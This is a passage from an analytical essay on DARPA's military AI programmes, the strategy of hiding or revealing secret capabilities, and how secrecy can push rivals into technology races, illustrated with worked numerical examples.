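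Some of the benefits came much later. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) credits the driverless scout with the next major advance in outdoor autonomous mobility. DARPA had also paid Carnegie Mellon University to build a cheaper vehicle of its own, and the university kept working on it. In 2007 a Carnegie Mellon team won the last of DARPA's three public contests for self-driving cars. That was 24 years after the plan, and companies did most of the later work to develop the cars.

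There is little sign that any of this surprised a rival. DARPA had published its goals and a timetable at the start, and the Soviet Union collapsed before the ten years ended. The American lead over Japan in AI and software grew, but Roland and Shiman give part of the credit to other programmes, computer makers and the entertainment industry.

### The case against automated war

Some computer scientists worried about what would happen if the armed forces came to rely on the results. In late 1984 and early 1985, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, of the new group Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, published a critique of the plan. They argued that AI software behaves sensibly only in situations its designers foresaw, and that wars are full of situations nobody foresaw. They added that nobody can rehearse a nuclear crisis realistically enough to find the errors beforehand,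 and that officials who believed in the technology would feel safer while becoming less safe. They were especially alarmed by a passage in the plan saying that defence against nuclear missiles would leave so little time that people would probably have to rely almost completely on automated systems.

Borning (1987) recounts that at 1:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska indicated that two submarine-launched missiles were heading for the United States. Bomber crews started their engines, but officers had time to question the warning and established that nothing was coming. A faulty computer chip had caused the false alarm.

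In its defence, DARPA said it had described the army's vehicle as a scout and the other two systems as assistants to a pilot and a naval staff, so people would still make the decisions. Cooper was less reassuring at a Senate hearing on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Senators Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden asked whether a president would have time to approve firing at Soviet missiles just after their launch. Cooper dismissed the question as hypothetical and grew irritated when they persisted. Biden replied that the exchange had convinced him that he did not want Cooper in charge of the programme. Cooper himself did not think the shield would work, and was glad to pass DARPA's share of the programme to a separate office.

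The critics were right that AI was not ready. Two members of the Pentagon's own review panel, the computer scientist Frederick Brooks and the engineer Robert Everett, had similar doubts. Everett thought the military needed a better understanding of its problems more than it needed faster computers. The critics' larger fear was that commanders would come to depend on unreliable systems in a crisis. This was not really tested in the 1980s, because almost nothing DARPA built worked well enough for commanders to depend on it.

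### Air Combat Evolution

DARPA started the Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019 to get pilots to trust AI enough to let it handle a dogfight. A pilot who could leave the flying to AI might command a group of uncrewed aircraft.

In August 2020 eight teams entered AI pilots in a contest of simulated dogfights. The winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five fights to none. Heron had trained its AI by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. An AI pilot of this kind is a neural network that takes in the positions, speeds and headings of both aircraft many times a second and outputs movements of the controls. At first these movements are random. The designers award points for, say, keeping the opponent in the gunsight, and deduct them for getting shot or hitting the ground. After each batch of fights, the training software adjusts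 the network to make moves that led to more points more likely.

In mathematical terms, training looks for the policy (the rule for choosing a move in each situation) with the highest expected value of

*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

where *r*ₜ is the number of points earned at step *t*. The number *γ* is slightly below 1, so points earned soon count for more than points earned later. Designers often make the network fight earlier versions of itself, which keeps the opponents about as good as it is.

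Because nobody shows the network how to fight, it may find moves that an instructor would never teach. Heron's AI often flew almost straight at its opponent and fired just before they passed. Human pilots are not allowed to do this in training because of the risk of collision. The AI had no such rule and no fear of dying, and it aimed well enough for the move to work. It also had its opponent's exact position at all times, which no real pilot has. A network trained this way learns to win in its simulation, and some of what it learns may fail in a real aircraft.

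From December 2022, AI pilots flew the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 whose computers can make it handle like other aircraft. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. In September 2023 the X-62A fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two came within about 600 metres of each other. DARPA did not say who won, but the safety pilots on board the X-62A never had to take over during the dogfights.

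DARPA (2026) announced in July that AI was flying at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in an F-16 from the ordinary fleet. Engineers had added a kit that connects the AI to the controls and sensors without changing the aircraft's core software. A pilot in the cockpit can change between human and AI control with a switch. Using ordinary F-16s may be more useful to the armed forces than another dogfight, because there is only one X-62A and the US Air Force has hundreds of F-16s. But seven years after the programme began, these are still test aircraft.

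The tests have mostly covered dogfights within visual range, which are now fairly rare. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that AI routinely flies mock versions of these fights and that the next step is combat beyond visual range, where pilots fire missiles at aircraft they can't see. An AI would have to work out from radar and other sensors how many aircraft are present and whose they are, while the enemy tries to jam and deceive those sensors. It would also have to coordinate with friendly aircraft and fire missiles that take a long time to arrive. Trial and error becomes harder too, because the accuracy of a simulation depends on its designers' guesses about enemy radars and missiles.

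DARPA is addressing this in a follow-on programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, which will use the converted F-16s to test several AI pilots at once. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who was managing the programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform in war and how far people could trust it.

Some of the earlier work has reached the air force through Shield AI, a defence company that bought Heron in 2021 and later supplied the flying software for one of the air force's prototype uncrewed fighters. DARPA streamed the 2020 contest live on the internet, so its result was no secret. Within a year the Chinese military's newspaper reported that an AI had beaten one of China's pilots in simulated dogfights. Chinese engineers may have been working on this already, or the American result may have encouraged them, but either way they weren't far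 behind.

### SCEPTER

Heron's head-on attack was a by-product of learning to win. In 2022, DARPA began SCEPTER (Strategic Chaos Engine for Planning, Tactics, Experimentation and Resiliency), a programme that deliberately sought unexpected moves for whole military operations. DARPA wanted software that would produce strategies human planners would not think of, but that would still make sense to experts who examined them. It had a similar aim in the 1980s, when its plans for Pearl Harbor included one system to simulate campaigns and another to help develop strategy for a whole theatre of war.

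There are too many possible plans to simulate each one in detail. If a commander has 20 units and each can do one of five things in the next hour, there are 5²⁰ combinations, or about 95 trillion, for that hour alone. A detailed military simulation may take minutes or hours to test one of them. SCEPTER's designers therefore proposed to search in a simplified model of the war, which leaves out most of the detail and runs very fast. Slower simulations that the military already trusts would then test the most promising plans, and human experts would review those that passed.

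The checking has to be good, because a search through millions of plans will also find plans that seem to work only because of flaws in the fast, simplified model. Suppose that only 100 of a million plans would really work, and that the fast model passes all of them along with 1% of the bad ones. That leaves about 10,100 plans, of which 1% are good. If the slow simulation makes mistakes at the same rate but for unrelated reasons, it cuts the bad plans to about 100, and half the remaining plans are good. If it shares the fast model's errors, it passes nearly all the bad plans again, and the share of good plans stays at about 1%. The two could easily share an error, for instance if both used the same wrong estimate of how an enemy commander would react.

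In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that commentators at first took for a mistake, but it helped to win the game. The program could explore such moves because the rules of Go are completely known. A program planning for a war with China would have no such complete set of rules. A plan that looks strange to human planners may simply be bad, and an enemy with similar software might have found it too.

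Very little is publicly known about SCEPTER's results. DARPA does not appear to have released an example of a plan the software found or a comparison with human planners, or to have said whether any command uses it. One would expect this silence whether the programme had failed or worked. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) reports some indirect evidence of failure. In November 2026 Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in US Army intelligence, complained that people had continuously overpromised automated intelligence analysis, which "doesn't exist today". A planning engine needs good estimates of the enemy, so it would suffer from the same weakness. However, Damchik might not know about a secret success elsewhere, or might not be free to mention it.

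### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from August 2023 to August 2025, offered $29.5 million in prizes for systems that would find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Its aim was purely defensive. Hospitals, power companies and armed forces depend on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, so an attacker who finds a flaw in it can surprise many victims at once.

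The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs. A system earned points for proving it had found a flaw by producing an input that triggered it, and more points for a patch that removed the flaw without breaking the program. Fast answers scored higher, and wrong ones reduced a team's total. Most finalists combined large language models with fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program many altered inputs until something goes wrong. The language models suggested where to look and wrote most of the patches.

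| Finalist | Final score | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.76 | $4 million |
| Trail of Bits | 219.35 | $3 million |
| Theori | 210.68 | $1.5 million |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.70 | – |
| Shellphish | 135.89 | – |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.03 | – |
| Lacrosse | 9.59 | – |

The seven finalists together found 54 planted flaws, more than three-quarters of the total, and patched 43. Teams in the semi-final a year earlier had found only 37%. The finalists also found 18 flaws that the organisers did not know about. The average task cost about $152, far less than a human expert would have charged.

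DARPA required the finalists to release their systems, so anyone, including attackers, can use them, as with GARD's tools. An attacker needs only the part that finds flaws. But defenders can run the tools on new code and fix the flaws they find before release, so that attackers can't exploit them. The advantage goes to whoever acts first, and many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers who may be slow to check and install patches. The contest is good evidence that defensive research can produce working tools in two years, but not yet that attackers are having less success, which would take years of data on real break-ins to establish.

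### Official figures on DARPA's handovers

Four programmes are a small sample, and official audits add only limited evidence. In 2015 GAO examined 150 programmes that DARPA had completed between 2010 and 2014, but the records were too inconsistent to calculate an overall success rate. Roland and Shiman suggest that DARPA may fail in 85% of its attempts, but this is a rough estimate that no auditor has confirmed.

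GAO examined ten programmes to see what helped them succeed. The two most important factors were demand from the military or commercial buyers, and a link to a field of lasting interest to DARPA. Working closely with the intended users and meeting clear technical goals also helped. Strategic Computing fits this pattern well. The navy helped to specify the planning systems built for it and tested them during development, while the army never had a requirement for a robot scout.

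One of DARPA's main arguments for seeking surprise is that soldiers cannot ask for what they have not imagined, yet its research seems most likely to reach them when they want it.

A programme can also fail after a successful handover to the armed forces. In the late 1990s DARPA and the army began the Future Combat System, a plan to fight on land with networked robots. The army took it up quickly, but the Secretary of Defense eventually cancelled it. DARPA's anniversary volume, *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency 1958–2018* (2018), calls the programme overly ambitious and says the army rushed it.

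Failures can also disappear from view. DARPA stopped publishing annual reports on Strategic Computing after 1988, and its director did not mention the programme by name at the budget hearings of March 1990. Funding continued, increasingly for faster computers for scientific work. Congress never asked for an accounting, though Roland and Shiman think it should require one for projects of this size.

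### Secret successes

One objection is that the successes may be classified. The best example is the F-117 stealth aircraft, which grew out of DARPA's research. It entered service in 1983, but the Pentagon did not acknowledge it until 1988. Anyone who judged DARPA in 1985 by what it showed the public would have seen a boxy white vehicle moving slowly along a road in Colorado and missed one of the most important weapons of the period.

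Some AI research has also been secret. SCORPIUS, a later addition to Strategic Computing, was meant to pick out submarines and bombers in aerial and satellite photographs, and the Central Intelligence Agency helped to pay for it. Strategic Computing's total cost is slightly uncertain because the Pentagon hides money for secret projects inside public budgets, and some of that money passed through the programme's budget. A former DARPA official told the historians that about as much secret money had flowed in as out, so the published total of $1 billion was roughly right.

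Choosing well-documented programmes also introduces a bias. DARPA has little reason to publicise work that depends on secrecy, so famous programmes are the least likely to surprise anybody. The public record supports the conclusion that DARPA's open AI programmes have surprised rivals little if at all, but it is not reliable evidence about the secret ones.

Secrecy hides failures as well as successes, and there is no reason to assume that secret programmes avoid the problems seen in public ones. Some of those problems may be worse in secret programmes, because fewer outsiders can point out mistakes. Large weapons tend to become public once armies use them, but software for breaking into networks might not. The public record is therefore probably a better guide to AI in aircraft and vehicles than to AI in cyber operations or intelligence.

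### The move to commercial AI

Another objection is that DARPA's record matters less than it used to, because companies now build the most capable AI. In the 2024 CSIS interview, Matt Turek of DARPA listed the turning points of the past decade or so, including a 2012 image-recognition program, a 2014 method of generating realistic images, and the language models behind ChatGPT. All came from universities or companies rather than weapons programmes. Turek also said that the leading systems learn from essentially all the data on the internet.

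Recent programmes already rely on commercial AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported the AI Cyber Challenge, and the finalists built their systems around commercial models. DARPA mainly contributed a hard problem, a fair way to score the answers, and prize money. Turek said that selling a technology commercially is sometimes the most efficient way to get it to the military, because a company with other customers can pay to maintain it.

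If the best models are sold commercially, a military surprise is more likely to come from a new use of one than from a new invention. The US Army's use of AI for target recognition, which DARPA was pursuing in the 1980s with SCORPIUS, may already be an example. According to Mitchell, Damchik said that AI had "really earned its place" there and attributed this partly to large language models. Such a use can stay secret even when the model is well known, because outsiders cannot see the military data, the tactics or the links to weapons.

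Such a surprise would probably be shorter-lived than the one stealth gave the United States, because a rival who learned of the new use could buy or download a similar model and try the same thing within months. It would also be harder for a rival to foresee. A foreign government could follow the driverless scout for years through DARPA's published plans and demonstrations, but it would have no such public record of what a staff officer does with a commercial model.

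## Is a military breakthrough worth more hidden or shown?

When secret research succeeds, the government that paid for it has to decide whether to tell anyone. Rivals cannot prepare for a capability they do not know about, but it cannot deter them either. If the government shows it to them, they may think again about starting a war, but they can also begin work on a countermeasure or a copy. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, quotes George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser, on one side of the problem: "There's no deterrence in a black program." ("Black" here means secret.)

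In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union makes the mistake of keeping a deterrent secret. It has built a Doomsday Machine that will destroy all life on earth if the United States launches a nuclear attack, but a rogue American general who doesn't know about the machine attacks. According to Mahnken, the real Soviet Union made a similar error by keeping quiet for some time about Perimetr, a system meant to ensure nuclear retaliation.

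A tank or a Doomsday Machine still works once the enemy knows about it. But Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, point out that many modern secrets lose much of their value once a rival knows of them, and they call these clandestine capabilities. For example, the United States has allegedly tried to disable North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic means, and if North Korea found the weaknesses that make this possible, it could fix them. Announcing a clandestine capability without proof does not solve the problem, because the rival has good reason to suspect a bluff.

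### Green and Long's theory

Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that a state in a long peacetime rivalry can gain by revealing some of its clandestine capabilities. Scholars had mostly expected states to always hide them. Before revealing one, a state should consider whether it has other ways of doing the same job and how easily its rival could respond.

| | Rival could counter it quickly | Rival would need years to counter it |
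|---|---|---|
| State has no substitute | Hide it | Depends on the political gain |
| State has substitutes | Depends on the political gain | Reveal it |

The value of revealing a capability also depends on timing, as Long explained in International Security's podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021). In a major war, a state will use what it has. In a crisis, revealing a capability may persuade the rival to back down, but the rival can then repair its weaknesses and raise the same dispute two years later. Long therefore thinks revealing is most useful in peacetime, when it can influence what the rival builds.

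Some invented numbers make the choice clearer. Suppose a government puts the chance of war at 10%. A new capability would be worth 100 in that war if it stayed secret, but only 40 if the enemy knew about it. Hiding it is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10. Revealing it is worth 0.1 × 40 = 4, plus any political gain, so revealing pays if that gain is more than 6. If the enemy's countermeasures are weak and the capability would still be worth 90, a gain above 1 is enough. In general, a state should reveal when

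*G* > *p*(*S* − *R*),

where *G* is the political gain, *p* the chance of war, and *S* and *R* the capability's value in war when secret and when revealed. If *p* rises to 50%, the gain in the first example has to exceed 30. This fits Long's view that states should do most of their revealing well before a war looks likely.

The most important political gain from revealing the capability would be a lower chance of war. Suppose that war would mean a loss of 200 for the country, before counting what the capability is worth. Hiding it then has an expected value of 0.1 × (100 − 200) = −10. If revealing it changes the chance of war to *q*, the expected value is *q* × (40 − 200), which is better than −10 only if *q* is below 6.25%. Revealing it therefore has to prevent more than a third of the wars that would otherwise happen. If countermeasures are weak and the revealed value is 90, it has to prevent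 only about one in eleven.

No government knows these numbers, and a lost advantage is easier to picture than a war that did not happen. Mahnken thinks officials will therefore tend to give the risks of disclosure more weight than the benefits.

### Submarines and other Cold War cases

Green and Long's main evidence comes from the American hunt for Soviet submarines carrying nuclear missiles. In the 1960s the US Navy was very good at tracking them. The United States kept this ability secret because it had few other ways to get such good warning of a major war, and it expected that the Soviet Union could fix the problem fairly easily. Then a spy ring led by John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, betrayed the secret. The Soviet navy began to use much longer-range missiles and kept its submarines closer to home, where it could protect them.

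The Americans needed years to recover some of what they had lost. By the 1980s they also believed that Soviet shipyards would struggle to build truly quiet submarines, however much the Soviets learned. Admirals now discussed the ability in open testimony to Congress. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets "the mountain" of American military and industrial strength, and to show them that it was too high to climb.

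This is good evidence that American officials treated the same kind of capability differently once they thought the rival less able to respond. It is weaker evidence that revealing the capability worked. Long considers the revelation fairly effective, but Soviet leaders had many other reasons in the 1980s to doubt that they could keep up. The earlier retreat to home waters also had more than one cause. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, observes that better missiles let the Soviet navy follow a long-standing preference for defence.

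Two smaller cases fit the theory. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying about it. The Americans had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive change to their communications. At about the same time, the United States allegedly had an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING, intended to interfere with Soviet military command, including command of nuclear forces. It kept this programme secret, apparently because the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. The account of CANOPY WING comes from East German intelligence sources, and in both cases Green and Long partly infer the motives from the outcome.

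A government can also reveal what a capability does while hiding how it works. Holmes, for example, suggests that a navy show it can hit ships from a certain distance without revealing technical data about the missile and its sensors. Green and Long think the United States did something similar with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviet Union see that stealth was real while apparently feeding Soviet spies false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviet Union had a system for countering stealth. The deception may have contributed to this, but stealth was also physically difficult to counter.

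### Leaks and copies

A government that tries to keep a capability secret may fail. Long admitted in International Security that he and Green had never found a satisfactory way to include this risk in their theory, although the Walker spy ring decided the outcome in their own main case. In the numerical example, suppose there is an even chance that the secret will leak before any war. Hiding the capability is then worth 7 instead of 10, and revealing it is better if the political gain is more than 3. A government that doubts it can keep a capability secret should therefore be more willing to reveal it for political gain before it leaks.

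In *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (2020), Allison and Herzog warned of diffusion, the spread of a technology to other countries. Green and Long replied in the same exchange of letters. The objection matters because a rival that copies a capability, rather than only countering it, can use it against the country that revealed it. The theory can account for this by lowering the capability's revealed value. If facing a copy in a war would reduce that value by 30, from 40 to 10, the political gain has to exceed 9. It is harder to include third countries, which might copy the technology and use it in their own quarrels.

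The danger of revealing a breakthrough depends on how much a rival learns from it. Knowing that stealth aircraft were possible did not let the Soviet Union build them quickly. The American press reported on the research in 1975, but the CIA concluded in 1984 that any Soviet stealth programme was probably at a very early stage and that deployment was unlikely before the 1990s.

Secrecy can make a weapon more expensive and harder to learn to use. It added perhaps 10–15% to the cost of the B-2 stealth bomber. In the 1860s the French army developed an early machine gun in such secrecy that it had little chance to work out how to use the weapon, which then made almost no difference in the war of 1870 against Prussia. Today, even in classified American wargames, many players lack permission to learn about the most secret programmes. They have to take it on trust that these weapons, which one wargamer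 described to Green and Long as "magic pixie dust", exist and will work.

### Selective disclosure and stealth

Mahnken, a former Pentagon official, wants governments to practise selective disclosure, which means revealing military secrets to provoke a useful response from a rival, such as heavy spending on defences. He says officials should first ask how much the rival would care about the capability, how the rival's bureaucracy would react, how quickly and at what cost the rival could counter it, and how soon their own side could take the next step. In a later article, Mahnken (2021) adds that states have guarded code-breaking and electronic warfare most closely because rivals can counter them quickly.

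Stealth is Mahnken's main example. In the mid-1970s DARPA paid for studies of an aircraft that radar could hardly detect, and from 1977 test aircraft flew against real Soviet radars almost undetected. In August 1980 Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, announced that the United States was working on stealth, but gave no sign that it was about to build operational aircraft. In 1986, three years after the F-117 entered service, the air force nearly used it to bomb Libya, but Brown's successor, Caspar Weinberger, was reluctant to reveal it. The Pentagon unveiled it in November 1988, and the B-2 twelve days later.

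By then the United States had unusually good information about how the Soviet Union would respond. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Soviet radar design bureau, spied for the Americans from 1977 to 1985. In 1985 American intelligence agencies estimated that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to stealth for at least another ten years. The United States risked little by showing the aircraft because it had a long lead and the Soviet Union could not catch up quickly.

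Mahnken presents the revelations of the F-117 and B-2 as part of a long effort to make the Soviet Union spend money, but his account also includes political and budgetary motives. Brown made his announcement during an election campaign, partly to answer criticism of President Carter's decision to cancel the B-1 bomber. The programme would also soon need budgets too large to hide. The Reagan administration, which had accused Carter of playing politics with the announcement, waited until just after the 1988 election to unveil the F-117.

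The cost of the revelations to the Soviet Union is also hard to estimate. Mahnken reports that Soviet spending on air defence rose by 8% a year after the F-117 entered service, but the Soviet Union had been spending heavily on air defence since 1945, and the F-117 was still officially secret during most of this rise. The case does show that a state can reveal a capability and keep its military value, since the F-117 did very well in the 1991 Gulf War.

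Mahnken also proposes ways to mislead the rival. A government could exaggerate a project's progress, hint at a breakthrough it has not made, or show off technology it has already abandoned. Mahnken thinks DARPA probably has a stock of cancelled projects it could show off this way. In the Cold War the Soviet Union developed an expensive interceptor, the MiG-25, and an expensive missile, the SA-5, in response to fast, high-flying American aircraft, most of which never entered service. The United States seems to have caused that waste by accident, and Mahnken would like it to cause such waste deliberately. If DARPA did this, a failed surprise-seeking programme could still be useful, but rivals would have more reason to distrust everything the agency announced.

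The United States tried to deceive the Soviet Union during its Homing Overlay Experiment, a series of missile defence tests in 1983 and 1984. Officials planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that a near miss would look like a hit, but the first three interceptors missed by too much. Before the fourth test, they removed the explosive but made the target easier for the interceptor's sensors to find, and then announced a success. The Pentagon later ended the deception because it was difficult to manage, tied up staff, and would have damaged America's reputation for superior technology if discovered.

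Making a rival spend money can also conflict with crisis stability. Mahnken suggests making competitors worry about the safety of their nuclear weapons, so that they spend more on protecting them and less on conventional forces. In Schelling's model, a country that seems able to destroy its rival's missiles raises the reward for striking first. The rival may eventually protect its missiles better, but until then both sides have more reason to attack early in a crisis, even if the demonstration was faked.

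### Revealing in a crisis

In 1982 the US Air Force asked the RAND Corporation, a research institute, whether revealing hidden capabilities could strengthen deterrence, particularly in a crisis. Lewis (1989) published an updated version of RAND's answer. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, 2024) returns to the question with a formal model of two rival states and identifies three situations in which revealing a secret capability during a crisis would be rational.

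When a rival greatly underestimates a state's strength, the state may correct the mistake by revealing a capability. Jensen and colleagues call this "revealing to substitute" because the demonstration replaces a more dangerous show of force, such as sending warships. This works only if the rival notices the demonstration and interprets it correctly.

When the two sides are about equally strong, a state may reveal a breakthrough to reduce risk if the rival's leaders are taking dangerous risks, perhaps because they fear losing power at home. The state hopes to remind them of the harm a war could do. To time the demonstration well, it needs detailed knowledge of those leaders and their politics.

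A state whose forces have done badly in a war may reveal new weapons to compensate. Jensen and colleagues expect Russia to show off more new weapons than the United States in the coming years, because the war in Ukraine has lowered other countries' opinion of the Russian military.

A simple calculation shows why gamblers are hard to deter. Suppose a leader values a disputed territory at 100, expects losses of 40 from a war, and thinks the chance of winning is 60%. Attacking is worth 60 − 40 = 20, so the leader attacks. If a demonstration lowers the expected chance of winning to 30%, attacking is worth −10, and a leader who loses nothing by backing down will do so. But a leader who would lose 30 at home by backing down still does better by attacking, unless the demonstration lowers the expected chance of winning below 10%.

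Mahnken shares Long's doubts about waiting for a crisis and thinks a new weapon is unlikely to outweigh the political reasons for a conflict. Jensen and colleagues themselves warn that a government under pressure to reveal may cause escalation or give the enemy time to develop a countermeasure. A sudden display could also look like preparation for an attack. The model shows when revealing would make sense if states reason as Jensen and colleagues assume. They illustrate it mostly with imagined crises over Taiwan and in the South China Sea, so they have not shown that real governments respond this way.

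### Why states keep each other guessing

Rivals may never tell each other enough to avoid a war that neither wants. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) study models in which two states start with no secrets from each other, choose how much to spend on arms, and then bargain. If the bargaining fails, they fight, and their arms affect the result. Meirowitz and Sartori prove for a large class of such models that each state has reason to keep the other unsure of its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

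Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and each can secretly buy arms for 10. If each is certain that the other will arm, and they always split equally, each ends up with 50 − 10 = 40. But a state that secretly bought nothing would still get its 50, because nobody would test its strength, so certainty that both will arm cannot last. Now suppose each is certain that the other will not arm. A state that secretly armed could attack and win, say, 80. After paying 10 for the arms and 10 for the war, it would have 60, more than the 50 from a settlement, so this certainty cannot last either. The states therefore arm unpredictably, and sometimes one demands more than the other will accept.

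So a government may hide its strength even if it plans no aggression and has no particular preference for secrecy. But the proof applies only to states that behave as the models assume, and it does not show how many real wars began this way.

Other researchers think that uncertainty can keep the peace. *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, argues that states are on average more careful when they are less sure how a war would end. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) says the outcome is less certain when several countries are about equally powerful, because any of them could join a war and change its course.

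The two views partly concern different kinds of uncertainty. Both sides have reason to be careful if neither knows whether a third country will join a war, but both may be too confident if each has a secret weapon that the other has not allowed for. Secret research can cause both effects, because a government that knows it has hidden weapons may also suspect that its rival does. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much each government thinks about what it doesn't know.

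### What is different about AI

Hiding military hardware has become harder. Commercial satellites photograph test sites, and anyone with a phone can photograph an aircraft. AI may also help to find other secrets. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe an arms race between hiding nuclear programmes and detecting them. AI software is easier to hide from satellites, but a well-placed spy could still find out about it. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* notes that outsiders can estimate a data centre's size from above but cannot tell what its computers are running.

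Someone who steals a trained AI model has a working copy, whereas someone who steals the plans of an aircraft still has to build it. This is a strong reason to guard the model, but a weaker reason to hide what it can do. A public demonstration doesn't give rivals the software, although it may suggest which methods are worth trying. Rivals learn more if they can use the model themselves, because they can then train their own model on its outputs, a technique called distillation.

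Countermeasures also differ in difficulty. If an AI system finds a flaw in an enemy's software, the enemy may need to change only a few lines of code once it learns of the flaw. By Green and Long's reasoning, such a flaw should stay secret if it is the only one. But a system that keeps finding new flaws makes each one easier to replace, so its owner could reveal one to prove its capability and keep the rest secret. This would work only until the enemy used similar AI to search its own software, which the tools from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge would help it do.

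Proving that an AI system would work in a war is much harder than showing that it exists. Holmes recalls that the strategist Edward Luttwak called advanced weapons "black boxes" in peacetime because outsiders cannot tell how well they would perform. Luttwak noticed that Soviet warships, with missiles and guns crowded on their decks, looked more impressive than better American ships that kept their missiles inside. An AI demonstration can mislead in the same way if the AI gets information that no real enemy would supply, as it did in Heron's simulated dogfights.

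Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has made a breakthrough in military AI. If the rival would claim a breakthrough whether or not it had one, the claim should leave that estimate at 20%. A demonstration is more informative, but only if a fake system would probably fail it. If a real system would pass 90% of the time and a fake one 30%, a pass raises the estimate to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.24), or about 43%. If only 5% of fakes would pass, the estimate rises to about 82%. To make a test that hard to fake, the rival might have to let outsiders choose the conditions and inspect the system, which would show them how to defeat it.

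Bluffing about AI is easy. A government might need only a film of a carefully prepared test, whereas the Soviet Union, at an air show in 1955, had to fly its few new bombers past the crowd in a way that made them look like a large fleet. *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019) models a related problem in cyberwar, in which a defender sends imperfect signals about its ability to retaliate and can't be sure who attacked it. In some of the model's outcomes, the signals deter the attacker. In another, they lead to more attacks, but the defender still gains by sending them. So far, there seems to be no well-documented case in which one state deterred another by revealing a military AI system.

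Governments also have less control over what rivals learn about AI than they had over stealth. The companies that build the leading models advertise what they can do, because they want customers. E. J. Herold, who has worked for IBM and NATO, told International Security that technology companies are not naturally inclined to secrecy, though they learn it quickly when a defence customer requires it.

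## Why can secret research push a rival to race?

A government can hide the results of its research more easily than the research itself. DARPA's aim and total budget are public, but its classified results are not. A foreign government therefore knows that the United States is trying to surprise other countries and roughly how much it is spending, but not whether it has succeeded. This uncertainty can start a race that neither country wants. More information would sometimes prevent the race, but in some models it makes the race more dangerous.

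### From suspicion to a race

When a rival's defence planners estimate how far the secret research has got, they have reason to lean towards the worst case, because guessing too high wastes money but guessing too low may lose a war. People who want research funding have a further reason to do so. DARPA's director, for example, used Japan's computer project to promote Strategic Computing to Congress.

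The rival then starts a programme of its own and keeps the results secret too. Analysts in the first country notice the spending, but cannot easily tell whether the rival is reacting to them or had already planned it. If they assume it was planned, they see their original programme as wise and ask for more money. Racing also encourages secrecy, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out, so each side may know less about the other as the race goes on.

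*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have "done nothing for the bomb" if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

Secret research does not always push a rival to race. The rival may have good spies or too little money, or it may decide that it is already safe enough. A rival that does race may have wanted the technology anyway. Chinese writers see new technology as a chance to overtake the United States, so a Chinese AI programme is not necessarily a reaction to an American one.

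### Two countries with a choice

This example uses invented numbers to show how secrecy can add to the pressure to race. Two countries each choose whether to restrain their research or race. The table gives the value of each outcome to the country making the choice, and the same table applies to the other country.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country restrains | 3 | 1 |
| Country races | 4 or 2.5 | 2 |

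If racing alone is worth 4, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Better information would not help here, because a country would still race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

If racing alone is worth only 2.5, a country prefers restraint as long as its rival also shows restraint. Let *p* be the chance that the rival does so. Restraint is then worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), and racing is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above two-thirds. This is a coordination game, sometimes called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, and secrecy can do damage in this kind of game.

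Suppose both countries intend to restrain themselves, and the first thinks there is a 75% chance that the second will. It then learns that the second has a large secret budget for AI research. It thinks a country restraining itself would have such a budget 50% of the time, perhaps for defensive work, and a racing country 90% of the time. Its estimate of the chance that the second is restraining itself therefore falls to 0.375 ÷ (0.375 + 0.225), or 62.5%. That is below two-thirds, so the first country races. When the second finds out, it races too, and the first takes this as proof that its suspicion was right. Both get a payoff of 2 instead of 3, even though the secret budget was harmless.

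### The prize and the danger

Whether AI is more like the first version or the second depends on what a country gains by winning and what it risks by hurrying. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) compares the two. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks.

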